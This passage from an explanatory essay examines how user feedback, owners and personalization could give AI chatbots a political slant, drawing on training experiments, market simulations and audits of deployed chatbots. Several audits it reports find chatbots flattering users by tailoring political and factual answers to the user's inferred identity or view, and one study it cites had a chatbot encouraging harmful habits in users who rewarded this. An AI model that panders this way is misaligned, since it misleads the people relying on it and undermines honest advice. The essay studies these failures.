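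Their remedy is for a service to send questions to its rivals and learn from the answers. This works if the service learns from a market leader known to be good, or if most of its rivals are good. Developers of language models already train on one another's outputs, a practice called distillation, which could keep chatbots similar even if their users differ.

### Training twin models on partisan feedback

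These theories assume that feedback from a particular audience changes a model's output. Törnberg and colleagues test that assumption on language models, starting from the choice experiment in which Republicans leaned toward Grok and Democrats toward Claude. They describe a possible "centrifugal alignment spiral", in which politically different users choose different models, their feedback pushes the models apart, and the difference affects the next round of choices.

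The study used three open models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. One copy of each was trained on simulated feedback from an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and another on feedback from an audience with those proportions reversed. The feedback came from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew Research Center survey questions that records how members of each party answered.

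1. The researchers took the 500 training questions on which the parties differed most, and the original model wrote eight answers to each.
2. For every question, they drew 50 simulated users from the 90/10 audience.
3. Each simulated user preferred the answer most popular with their party and rejected the least popular.
4. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model, then adjusted each copy.

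The third step makes the feedback much more partisan than real ratings would be. If 70 per cent of Democrats choose one of two answers and 70 per cent of Republicans choose the other, real raters from an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans would prefer the Democratic answer 66 per cent of the time. The simulated audience prefers it 90 per cent of the time, because every simulated user chooses their party's majority answer. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they made the signal strong on purpose.

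The twins then answered 160 new questions that also divided the parties. On average over five complete runs, the Qwen twins gave different answers to 40.9 per cent of the questions, the GPT-OSS twins to 20.6 per cent and the Mistral twins to 12.1 per cent. In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. With gentler training, the Qwen twins differed on only 3.1 per cent of the questions and the Mistral twins on 3.8 per cent.

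Some of the disagreement is probably random, but the amount is unknown because the researchers did not train any pair on the same audience for comparison. The political part is also smaller than the percentages suggest. The researchers scored each answer by subtracting its support among Republicans from its support among Democrats, so an answer chosen by 50 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans would score 0.10. The update rates they calculated for a later simulation imply that the twins' average scores differed by only about 0.02 to 0.045 under the stronger training.

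The shift could also reach subjects that the feedback didn't cover. The researchers removed all questions on one of four broad subjects from the training, then tested the twins on that subject. The Qwen twins still chose different answers to 39.8 per cent of the questions with one wording of the instructions and 33.7 per cent with another, and they kept at least two-thirds of their partisan difference. Mistral's partisan shift was consistent mainly on economic policy and welfare, and the direction of GPT-OSS's shift varied with the subject and the wording. The foreign-policy test had only eight questions, so its results mean little.

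### More feedback and shared feedback

In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the twins disagreed on 20.6 per cent of new questions when 10 simulated users gave feedback on each training question, 26.9 per cent with 20 users, and 32.9 per cent with 50. The researchers then kept 20 users per question and replaced some of each twin's partisan feedback with pooled feedback from the general survey population.

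| Share of feedback from the general population | Questions the twins answered differently |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The first row has the same settings as the earlier test with 20 users, which gave 26.9 per cent, so chance alone can move the result by about five points. The rise with more users is therefore uncertain, because each step was only about six points. The fall from pooling was 28 points, far more than chance is likely to explain.

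A company can pool feedback only from people it can reach. If 60 per cent of its users belong to one party and it knows users' politics, it could give each rating from the other party one and a half times the weight. It could also hire a balanced group of raters. But Törnberg and colleagues think that if each company attracts a different public, preventing divergence might require companies to cooperate, for example by sharing a reference dataset. Someone would then have to decide whose preferences that dataset represents.

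### A simulated market of four chatbots

To see what happens when choice and training influence each other repeatedly, the researchers simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots over 100 rounds. Users have fixed positions from −1 (left) to 1 (right) in two equally large camps centered on −0.4 and 0.4. The chatbots start near 0 with small random differences. In each round, a user at position x rates a chatbot at position z by

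U = −α|x − z| + ρ

The first term is the political distance between them, and α sets how much users care about it. The second is a bonus that applies only to the chatbot the user chose last time. The probability of choosing a chatbot is its e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all four. Each user then gives feedback equal to their own position plus some random noise, and every chatbot moves:

new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

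Here f is the average feedback from the chatbot's own users, η (eta) sets how strongly the chatbot responds to that feedback, and λ (lambda) is regularization, which pulls all the chatbots back toward 0. The main simulation used α = 4, η = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and no bonus for repeat choice.

Suppose half the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4, and the four chatbots are at −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. In one round, the chatbot at 0.1 gets 36 per cent of the users on the right and 16 per cent of those on the left, so its users average 0.152. That is further right than the chatbot, so it moves to 0.1016. The table shows how this step changes under other settings. The row with repeat choice gives the audience after users' habits have settled.

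| Setting | Average feedback to the chatbot at 0.1 | Its next position |
|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.152 | 0.1016 |
| Stronger regularization (λ = 0.05) | 0.152 | 0.0976 |
| Pooled or shuffled feedback | 0 | 0.0940 |
| Users care half as much about politics (α = 2) | 0.079 | 0.0979 |
| The same, with a bonus for repeat choice (ρ = 1.99) | 0.124 | 0.1002 |

These tiny steps add up over many rounds. In the main simulation, the chatbots grew further apart, and so did their audiences. The chatbots' final positions correlated at 0.974 with their starting positions, so one that began slightly to the right of its rivals usually stayed there and moved further out, although no company had chosen a political position. Shuffling the feedback, so that users chose as before but their reactions went to randomly selected chatbots, removed most of the divergence. Pooling had a similar effect, stronger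 regularization reduced the divergence, and repeat choice increased it.

Törnberg and colleagues looked for the point at which the differences start to grow by running the simulation with many combinations of settings. For chatbots that are still close together, the rules also give an approximate threshold. Differences grow only if

α × (users' average distance from the center) > 1 + λ/η

With the main settings, users' average distance from the center is about 0.41 and the right-hand side is 1.2, so α has to be above about 2.9. Below that, a chatbot's audience is too mixed to pull it outward, and any initial differences shrink.

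Whether real users are above this threshold depends on how far apart they think the chatbots are politically, which nobody has measured. The choice experiment found gaps between the parties of 10.3 and 19.9 percentage points, but the same gap can come from users who care a lot about a small political difference or a little about a large one. The two gaps imply α of about 2.1 and 4.0 if users saw the chatbots as 0.1 apart on the scale, and about 1.0 and 2.0 if they saw them as 0.2 apart. Only the highest of these four values is above the threshold of 2.9. With the repeat-choice bonus, the threshold falls to about 1.8, and three of the four are above it. Törnberg and colleagues derived the bonus from the 71 per cent rate of repeat choice, which may not reflect habit alone.

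The researchers say that the main simulation's α of 4 is near the top of the plausible range. They claim only that chatbots could diverge under conditions that can't yet be ruled out.

### What nobody has tested

The simulated users reward a chatbot for matching their own position exactly. In Stray and colleagues' data, however, one-sided answers outscored balanced ones only when about 78 per cent of the audience was on one side. The 90/10 audiences in the training experiment are well above that threshold, but the roughly 60/40 audiences that the choice experiment implies are below it. A chatbot with a 60/40 audience might get the best ratings by staying balanced, but the simulation's update rule would move it toward the larger camp.

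The penalty in the simulation always pulls toward the same neutral point, but a real company might use its latest model as the reference, which would make real chatbots more likely to drift than the simulated ones. Extra rewards for accuracy or balance would make drift less likely.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people would notice the differences that feedback produces. The choice experiment used existing products, which have reputations and differ in quality. No one has asked people to choose between the twins, whose average difference in partisan support was a few percentage points at most. If users can't tell them apart, feedback could change the chatbots slightly without affecting who uses them, and there would be no loop. Törnberg and colleagues propose testing this by having people choose between the twins without knowing how they were trained.

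### The slant of deployed chatbots

If chatbots already followed their audiences, those with more Republican users should answer further to the right. In 2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models and classified each answer as giving only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The table combines the results, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, with what is known about each chatbot's users.

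| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Evidence about its users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | Hundreds of millions of people worldwide |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | No party data |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | Offered by a right-wing social network |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | Democrats likelier to choose Claude |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | Republicans likelier to choose Grok |
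| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | No party data |

Claude and Grok attract users from different parties, but their shares of left-only answers are almost the same. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 30 questions, in which case the two models would differ by one answer. Grok was to the right of its rivals in that it gave the most right-only answers, but it still gave left-only answers more often. OpenAI's model was the most one-sided, although ChatGPT's users are unlikely to all be on the left. Gemini gave both sides 93 per cent of the time, which might suit a company trying to keep a mixed audience, but caution about political controversy would have the same result.

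On some of the test's questions, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus, and The Decoder points out that a left-only answer may then simply be accurate. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, also argue that standard questionnaires partly measure how a model adapts to the kind of person it infers is asking. A left-leaning score could therefore come partly from the model adapting to a researcher it infers is on the left.

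The same models also lean differently in different countries. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots before the Swedish election of 2026 and found that their answers tended toward the positions of the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party. In a similar American test, every model leaned toward the Democrats. The political text available about each country is a simpler explanation for this difference than feedback from its users. The Swedish result looks a little like a supplier matching its national market, but the American result fits that pattern less well, because the country had a Republican president.

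### Audience or owner

Grok's move to the right is the best candidate for a chatbot that followed its audience, but the timing suggests that its owner had more to do with it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how, in July 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. Within a day, a new version of Grok named low birth rates instead. Musk was reacting to one answer he disliked, and he didn't wait for ratings from Grok's users. A *New York Times* analysis that Brookings cites found that answers to more than half of a set of political questions moved right between the May and July versions.

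Grok's change was uneven. Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025. Grok had moved clearly to the right of earlier results on the Political Compass Test, but a Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". In the *Washington Post* test, its answer on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public position, while many of its other answers leaned left. The Decoder suggests that someone intervened on particular topics, and that the rest of Grok's answers reflect training on the same data as its rivals, or even on their outputs. Mistral and GPT-OSS also changed unevenly in the training experiments, so we can't tell from unevenness alone whether an owner or an audience moved a model.

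*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 using scripted users who differed only in their politics. Grok 4.3 still adapted its answers on abortion to conservative users but no longer did so for liberal ones. This change could reflect an effort to please Republican customers or the preferences of an owner with conservative views. Timoneda notes that companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell which step of development produced such behavior.

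Two other chatbots come from companies that set out to serve conservatives. Brookings rated Gab's Arya the most conservative of the seven, although it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 per cent of the questions. The *Washington Post* found that Arya gave left-only answers much more often than right-only ones. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the Brookings quizzes made chatbots pick from fixed answers while the *Post* classified the arguments they gave, and Gab may also have changed the model between the two tests. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, scored left of center on both quizzes despite citing mostly conservative outlets. It runs on Perplexity's technology, and Truth Social seems to have changed mainly the sources. That may be enough to attract conservatives, since people in He, Horne and Nevo's experiment chose between two fact-checkers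 after seeing lists of their sources.

In both cases, the company picked an audience and then tried to build a product for it, which is demand-driven slant without a feedback loop. Developers can also affect a model's politics unintentionally. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* adds that a model's answers depend partly on the language in which people use it.

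Grok's users may still have played a role. xAI compared versions of Grok 4.1 on live traffic before release, so users' reactions could have favored one political tone over another. Monthly figures on the politics of Grok's users before and after July 2025 would show whether the audience moved right before the chatbot did. Another test would be an issue on which Musk disagrees with most of Grok's Republican users. If Grok's answers followed Musk on that issue through several updates despite poor ratings, the slant would be the owner's, as it was at the stations Sinclair bought.

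## What changes when every user can get a different answer

The debate over whether Grok follows its owner or its audience assumes that a chatbot has one political position. A newspaper edition or a video does, because everyone who reads or watches it gets the same content. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, so it can tell a supporter of the mayor that the budget cuts saved money and tell an opponent that the cuts closed the library. Giving users different answers based on what the system knows or infers about them is called personalization.

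### Slant that costs no readers

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a publisher without rivals slants toward the middle of her market, because if she moved toward one end she would lose readers at the other. A chatbot company that knows each user's beliefs can apply the same formula to one user at a time. In the example with beliefs spread evenly from −1 to 1, readers at the two ends would pay at most 5 for the newspaper slanted toward the middle but 5.5 for a version slanted toward their own belief, so the company gains at both ends without losing anyone.

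Tailored news isn't necessarily more slanted than what newspapers print. On Mullainathan and Shleifer's measure of bias, it scores 0.33 in the same example, compared with 0.25 for the single newspaper and 0.81 for two competing ones. The two newspapers slanted beyond their readers' beliefs to avoid a price war. Two chatbots that both tailor their answers have no reason to do this, because each user has only one set of beliefs to cater to, and a chatbot that slanted further than the user liked would lose that user.

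Tailoring removes one benefit of having opposed newspapers, which is that someone who reads both can piece together the facts that each left out. Two chatbots that tailor their answers to the same person may leave out the same facts.

In the approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected, taking a side in an answer given to everybody raised approval only if about 78 per cent of users were on that side. If a company tailors its answers, taking sides can raise approval even when users are evenly split, as long as the company guesses each user's side correctly about 78 per cent of the time.

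Users also have less reason to leave. The outlet in the 100-reader illustration lost 95 readers because it could take only one position on the scale. If a chatbot can take a position close to each user's, its audience may stay politically mixed, and its slant would not show up in who uses it.

### No front page to compare

Anyone can buy two newspapers and compare them, and a rival can print the story that an editor buried. Timoneda describes a newspaper's editorial policy as a limiting case, in which the text is the same for every reader. With a chatbot, unequal treatment appears only when conversations are compared. A user who gets a partisan answer can't see that someone else got the opposite one, and neither can a competitor. Social media feeds also differ between people, but they select among posts that other people can find.

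Average scores also hide tailoring. Suppose that researchers score answers about abortion from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal) and count a refusal as 5. With equal numbers of liberal and conservative users, a chatbot that refuses everyone averages 5, and so does one whose answers score 9 for liberals and 1 for conservatives. The two Grok releases that Timoneda compared differed in how they treated liberal users, but their averages were similar, at 5.10 and 4.72.

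The secrecy is incomplete. Users can post screenshots, as they did after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and Grok's replies on X are public. A company caught telling opposite things to users with opposing views may look manipulative, so it has some reason to do this less on subjects that people discuss with each other. Several research teams have also posed as different users to see how the answers vary.

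### When users say who they are

Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, with and without a sentence about who was asking. They measured how often each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When it began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, a drop of 28 to 62 points depending on the model. With "progressive Democrat" instead, the share was between 85 and 93 per cent.

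The researchers' main measure was the distance between a model's answers and those of the party named. By that measure, the shift toward conservatives was eight times the shift toward progressives. They suggest the models already treat an unidentified questioner as someone on the left. In a separate test with 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time when the questioner gave no identity, 87 per cent for a progressive and 19 per cent for a conservative.

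A model may instead take the introduction as an instruction to answer the way a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this may explain part of the shift but doubt that it explains all of it, because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, whereas a model with firm views should resist. But role-play would produce the same pattern, because if every model gave a typical conservative's answer, those that started further left would move further.

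People don't usually tell a chatbot which party they support, but they may reveal their politics by arguing for something. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the two signals separately. They asked 13 models to comment on invented news events that contained evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user's political group but gave no opinion. Others included an argument for one side with no clue about who wrote it. Three AI judges scored the comments from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

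All 13 models moved toward the views they associated with the user's group, although the user hadn't expressed any. The gap between a model's rightward and leftward shifts was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama-3.3-70B. When the user gave an opinion but no identity, Llama's gap was 10.3, while Kimi moved away from the user's argument, with a gap of −5.2. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have rated Kimi as unlikely to flatter users. Across the 13 models, sensitivity to identity and sensitivity to stated opinions had a correlation of −0.76.

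In one combination, a user from a strongly conservative group argued for a left-wing position, and Kimi's answer moved 6.9 points to the right. A newspaper editor learns what readers want from what they buy, but a chatbot that tailors its answers to a user's group may give her that group's opinions even when she has just disagreed with them.

Tailoring by group was also somewhat harder to detect. The judges found that comments left out one side's facts 9 per cent of the time when the model had no information about the user, 20 per cent when it was given the user's group, and 28 per cent when it was given the user's opinion. These figures may overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the prompts described the background of the user the models were writing for, which encourages tailoring.

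### When politics comes out in conversation

Timoneda's preregistered study came closer to ordinary use. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users chatted with six assistants and gradually revealed their views, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the replies, and any reply that described both sides without taking a position counted as a refusal.

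The table shows the results for abortion, where 10 means legal in all cases. The last column shows how many points, on a similar scale from 0 to 10, the answers to a control question about pineapple on pizza moved between a user who disliked it and a user who liked it.

| Assistant | Abortion answers refused | Lowest and highest average, by type of user | Movement on pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | 5.1 |
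| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers for most users | 3.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | 7.6 |

Every assistant tailored its answers about pizza, even Gemma, which refused every question about abortion. Timoneda concludes that the assistants' restraint on politics is a policy, not an inability to tailor answers.

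Claude treated users differently mainly in whether it answered. It took a position in 35 per cent of its replies to strongly conservative users and refused in 97 per cent of its replies to everyone else. The positions it gave those conservatives were sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative, so it was not simply agreeing with them.

DeepSeek and Mistral usually refused to answer the direct question, but they had already taken sides while users were describing their views. DeepSeek's last reply before the question averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. An audit of only the answers to the question would miss this.

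The ranges for assistants that mostly refused are based on few answers. If the refused answers had all gone whichever way most weakens the pattern, only GPT's tailoring on abortion would remain. GPT-5.5 and Claude were also the two judges, although the results were much the same with either judge alone.

GPT tailored its answers on abortion nearly evenly to liberals and conservatives, unlike the lopsided shifts in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. Its answers averaged 6.79 without any information about the user, and were about 1.6 points higher for liberals and about 2.0 points lower for conservatives. Abortion is one issue, while Törnberg and Schimmel used 500 questions and older models. The format may matter too, because they made the models pick a letter, which leaves little room to hedge or refuse. Their users also named a party, whereas Timoneda's users gave opinions, and Fu and colleagues'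 results suggest that a model can react very differently to the two.

Tailoring was much weaker on settled questions. All six assistants condemned Nazism to a user who sympathized with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave skeptics and believers almost the same answer. Gemma refused to take a position about half the time with skeptics. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 with strong skeptics. Company policy may not explain all of these results. A model could also condemn Nazism to every user because nearly everything in its training text about Nazism condemns it.

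*AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint that audits ChatGPT and Grok, found that the chatbots tailored their answers on factual subjects too. Language models played partisan users and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, recommended different news sources to different partisans, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

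Timoneda's results on vaccine safety, by contrast, resembled those on climate change. The two audits may both be right, because they measured different things. Timoneda scored the position a chatbot took when pressed, while *AI Pandering* also counted agreement and validation along the way. A chatbot could tell a worried parent that her concerns are reasonable and still say that vaccines are safe. Even a perfectly accurate chatbot would also agree with some users, since those who trust vaccines already hold the view the evidence supports.

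Tailoring can also carry over from one conversation to the next. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up ChatGPT accounts whose stored memories or custom instructions (standing notes that a user writes about herself) held typical Republican or Democratic views on four subjects. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers to the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more, and answers to the Democratic one mentioned "democracy" and "global" more. Eight questions are too few to measure the difference reliably. Even so, a user may not connect an answer she gets today with custom instructions she wrote a year ago.

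### Whether feedback teaches a chatbot to tailor

The audits don't show why deployed chatbots tailor their answers to each user. A model may have learned to do this from text in which like-minded people talk to each other, from paid raters, from users' ratings or from its company's instructions.

The clearest evidence that user feedback can teach a chatbot to treat users differently is still the 2024 therapy test by Williams and colleagues. In that test, a chatbot learned from simulated ratings to encourage harmful habits only in the few users who rewarded this. The later audits found unequal treatment in real products, but none traced it to ratings.

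Törnberg and colleagues applied the idea to politics in a more recent training experiment. Besides training twin models on partisan audiences, they trained one copy of each model on an even mixture of Democratic and Republican feedback. Every example was labelled with the user's party, so the model could learn to answer each party differently without moving left or right overall. On 160 new questions, changing the label from Democrat to Republican changed Mistral-7B's answer 19 to 24 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-1.5B's 3 to 4 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS's results depended on the wording of the prompt.

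This reversed the result with partisan audiences, where the Mistral twins had diverged least and the Qwen twins most. Törnberg and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which a model that can adapt to each user doesn't have to shift as much overall. But they trained each model family only once in this test and call the result exploratory. Even if adapting to users and shifting overall were unrelated, any two families would rank in opposite orders on them half the time. Mistral-7B is also several times larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B, which may make it better at learning separate rules for different users.

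The experiment shows a limit of pooling feedback. Drawing feedback from both parties nearly stopped the twins from diverging, but here a balanced mixture taught Mistral to tailor its answers because the training data indicated who had supplied each preference. A company that wanted to prevent both divergence and tailoring would also have to remove clues about users' politics from the training data, or penalize answers that change with those clues.

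### An adviser that wants users to feel good

Users could in principle protect themselves by discounting answers that seem too agreeable. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses how well this works. In its model, an AI has more information than the person it advises, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the person feels. It therefore tilts its advice toward what the person would like to believe.

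In a simplified example with invented numbers, a council's accounts came in at −3, on a scale where 0 is an ordinary year. The chatbot reports a figure two-thirds of the way from what the user wants to hear to the truth. A supporter of the mayor would like to hear 6, so the chatbot tells her 0. An opponent would like to hear −6, so it tells him −4. If both take their answers at face value, they disagree by 4 points about the accounts because they wanted different things to be true. Egorov and Sonin say that users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information in this way, which can lead to polarization.

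A user who understands how the chatbot slants its answers can correct for the slant but still learns less. If the accounts had come in at 3 instead of −3, the chatbot would have told the mayor's supporter 4 instead of 0, so a 6-point difference in the facts shrinks to 4 points in the answers. She could work backwards from exact figures, but answers are usually in words, and smaller differences are easier to miss. Egorov and Sonin also find that users' sophistication can make the AI's messages worse, even as it helps users interpret them.

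Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when people's wishes and beliefs differ, whereas the usual worry about echo chambers concerns people whose wishes and beliefs agree. Suppose the mayor's supporter has seen the library close and expects a result of about −3, and that her expectations are right on average. If she hopes for 6, the answers she hears will be 3 points too high on average, and she may abandon a justified doubt. If she instead had good reason to expect the 6 she hopes for, the tilt would average zero. If she expected 6 but the true figure were −3, an answer of 0 would still bring her closer to the truth.

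They also predict that better-informed people get less tilted and more informative advice. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, newspapers similarly have an incentive to slant less when readers have other evidence. The people who rely most on a chatbot would then get the worst advice from it.

An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann suggests that advice can be useful even when it favors the user's initial view. Talking to a chatbot moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings on average, even though most of the points it raised supported those leanings. Most predictions in their survey of experts were wrong about this. People may already know the arguments for their own side, so they may learn more from the minority of points that oppose it. However, many of the tasks had nothing to do with politics, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions where people badly want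 a particular answer.

Egorov and Sonin propose varying a user's stated wishes and beliefs separately to measure how far an AI's answers follow the facts. For example, researchers could script one user who hopes a tax cut worked but doubts it did, and another who hopes it failed but thinks it worked. Fu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they varied who the user was and what the user argued, and a person can argue for a policy without expecting it to work.
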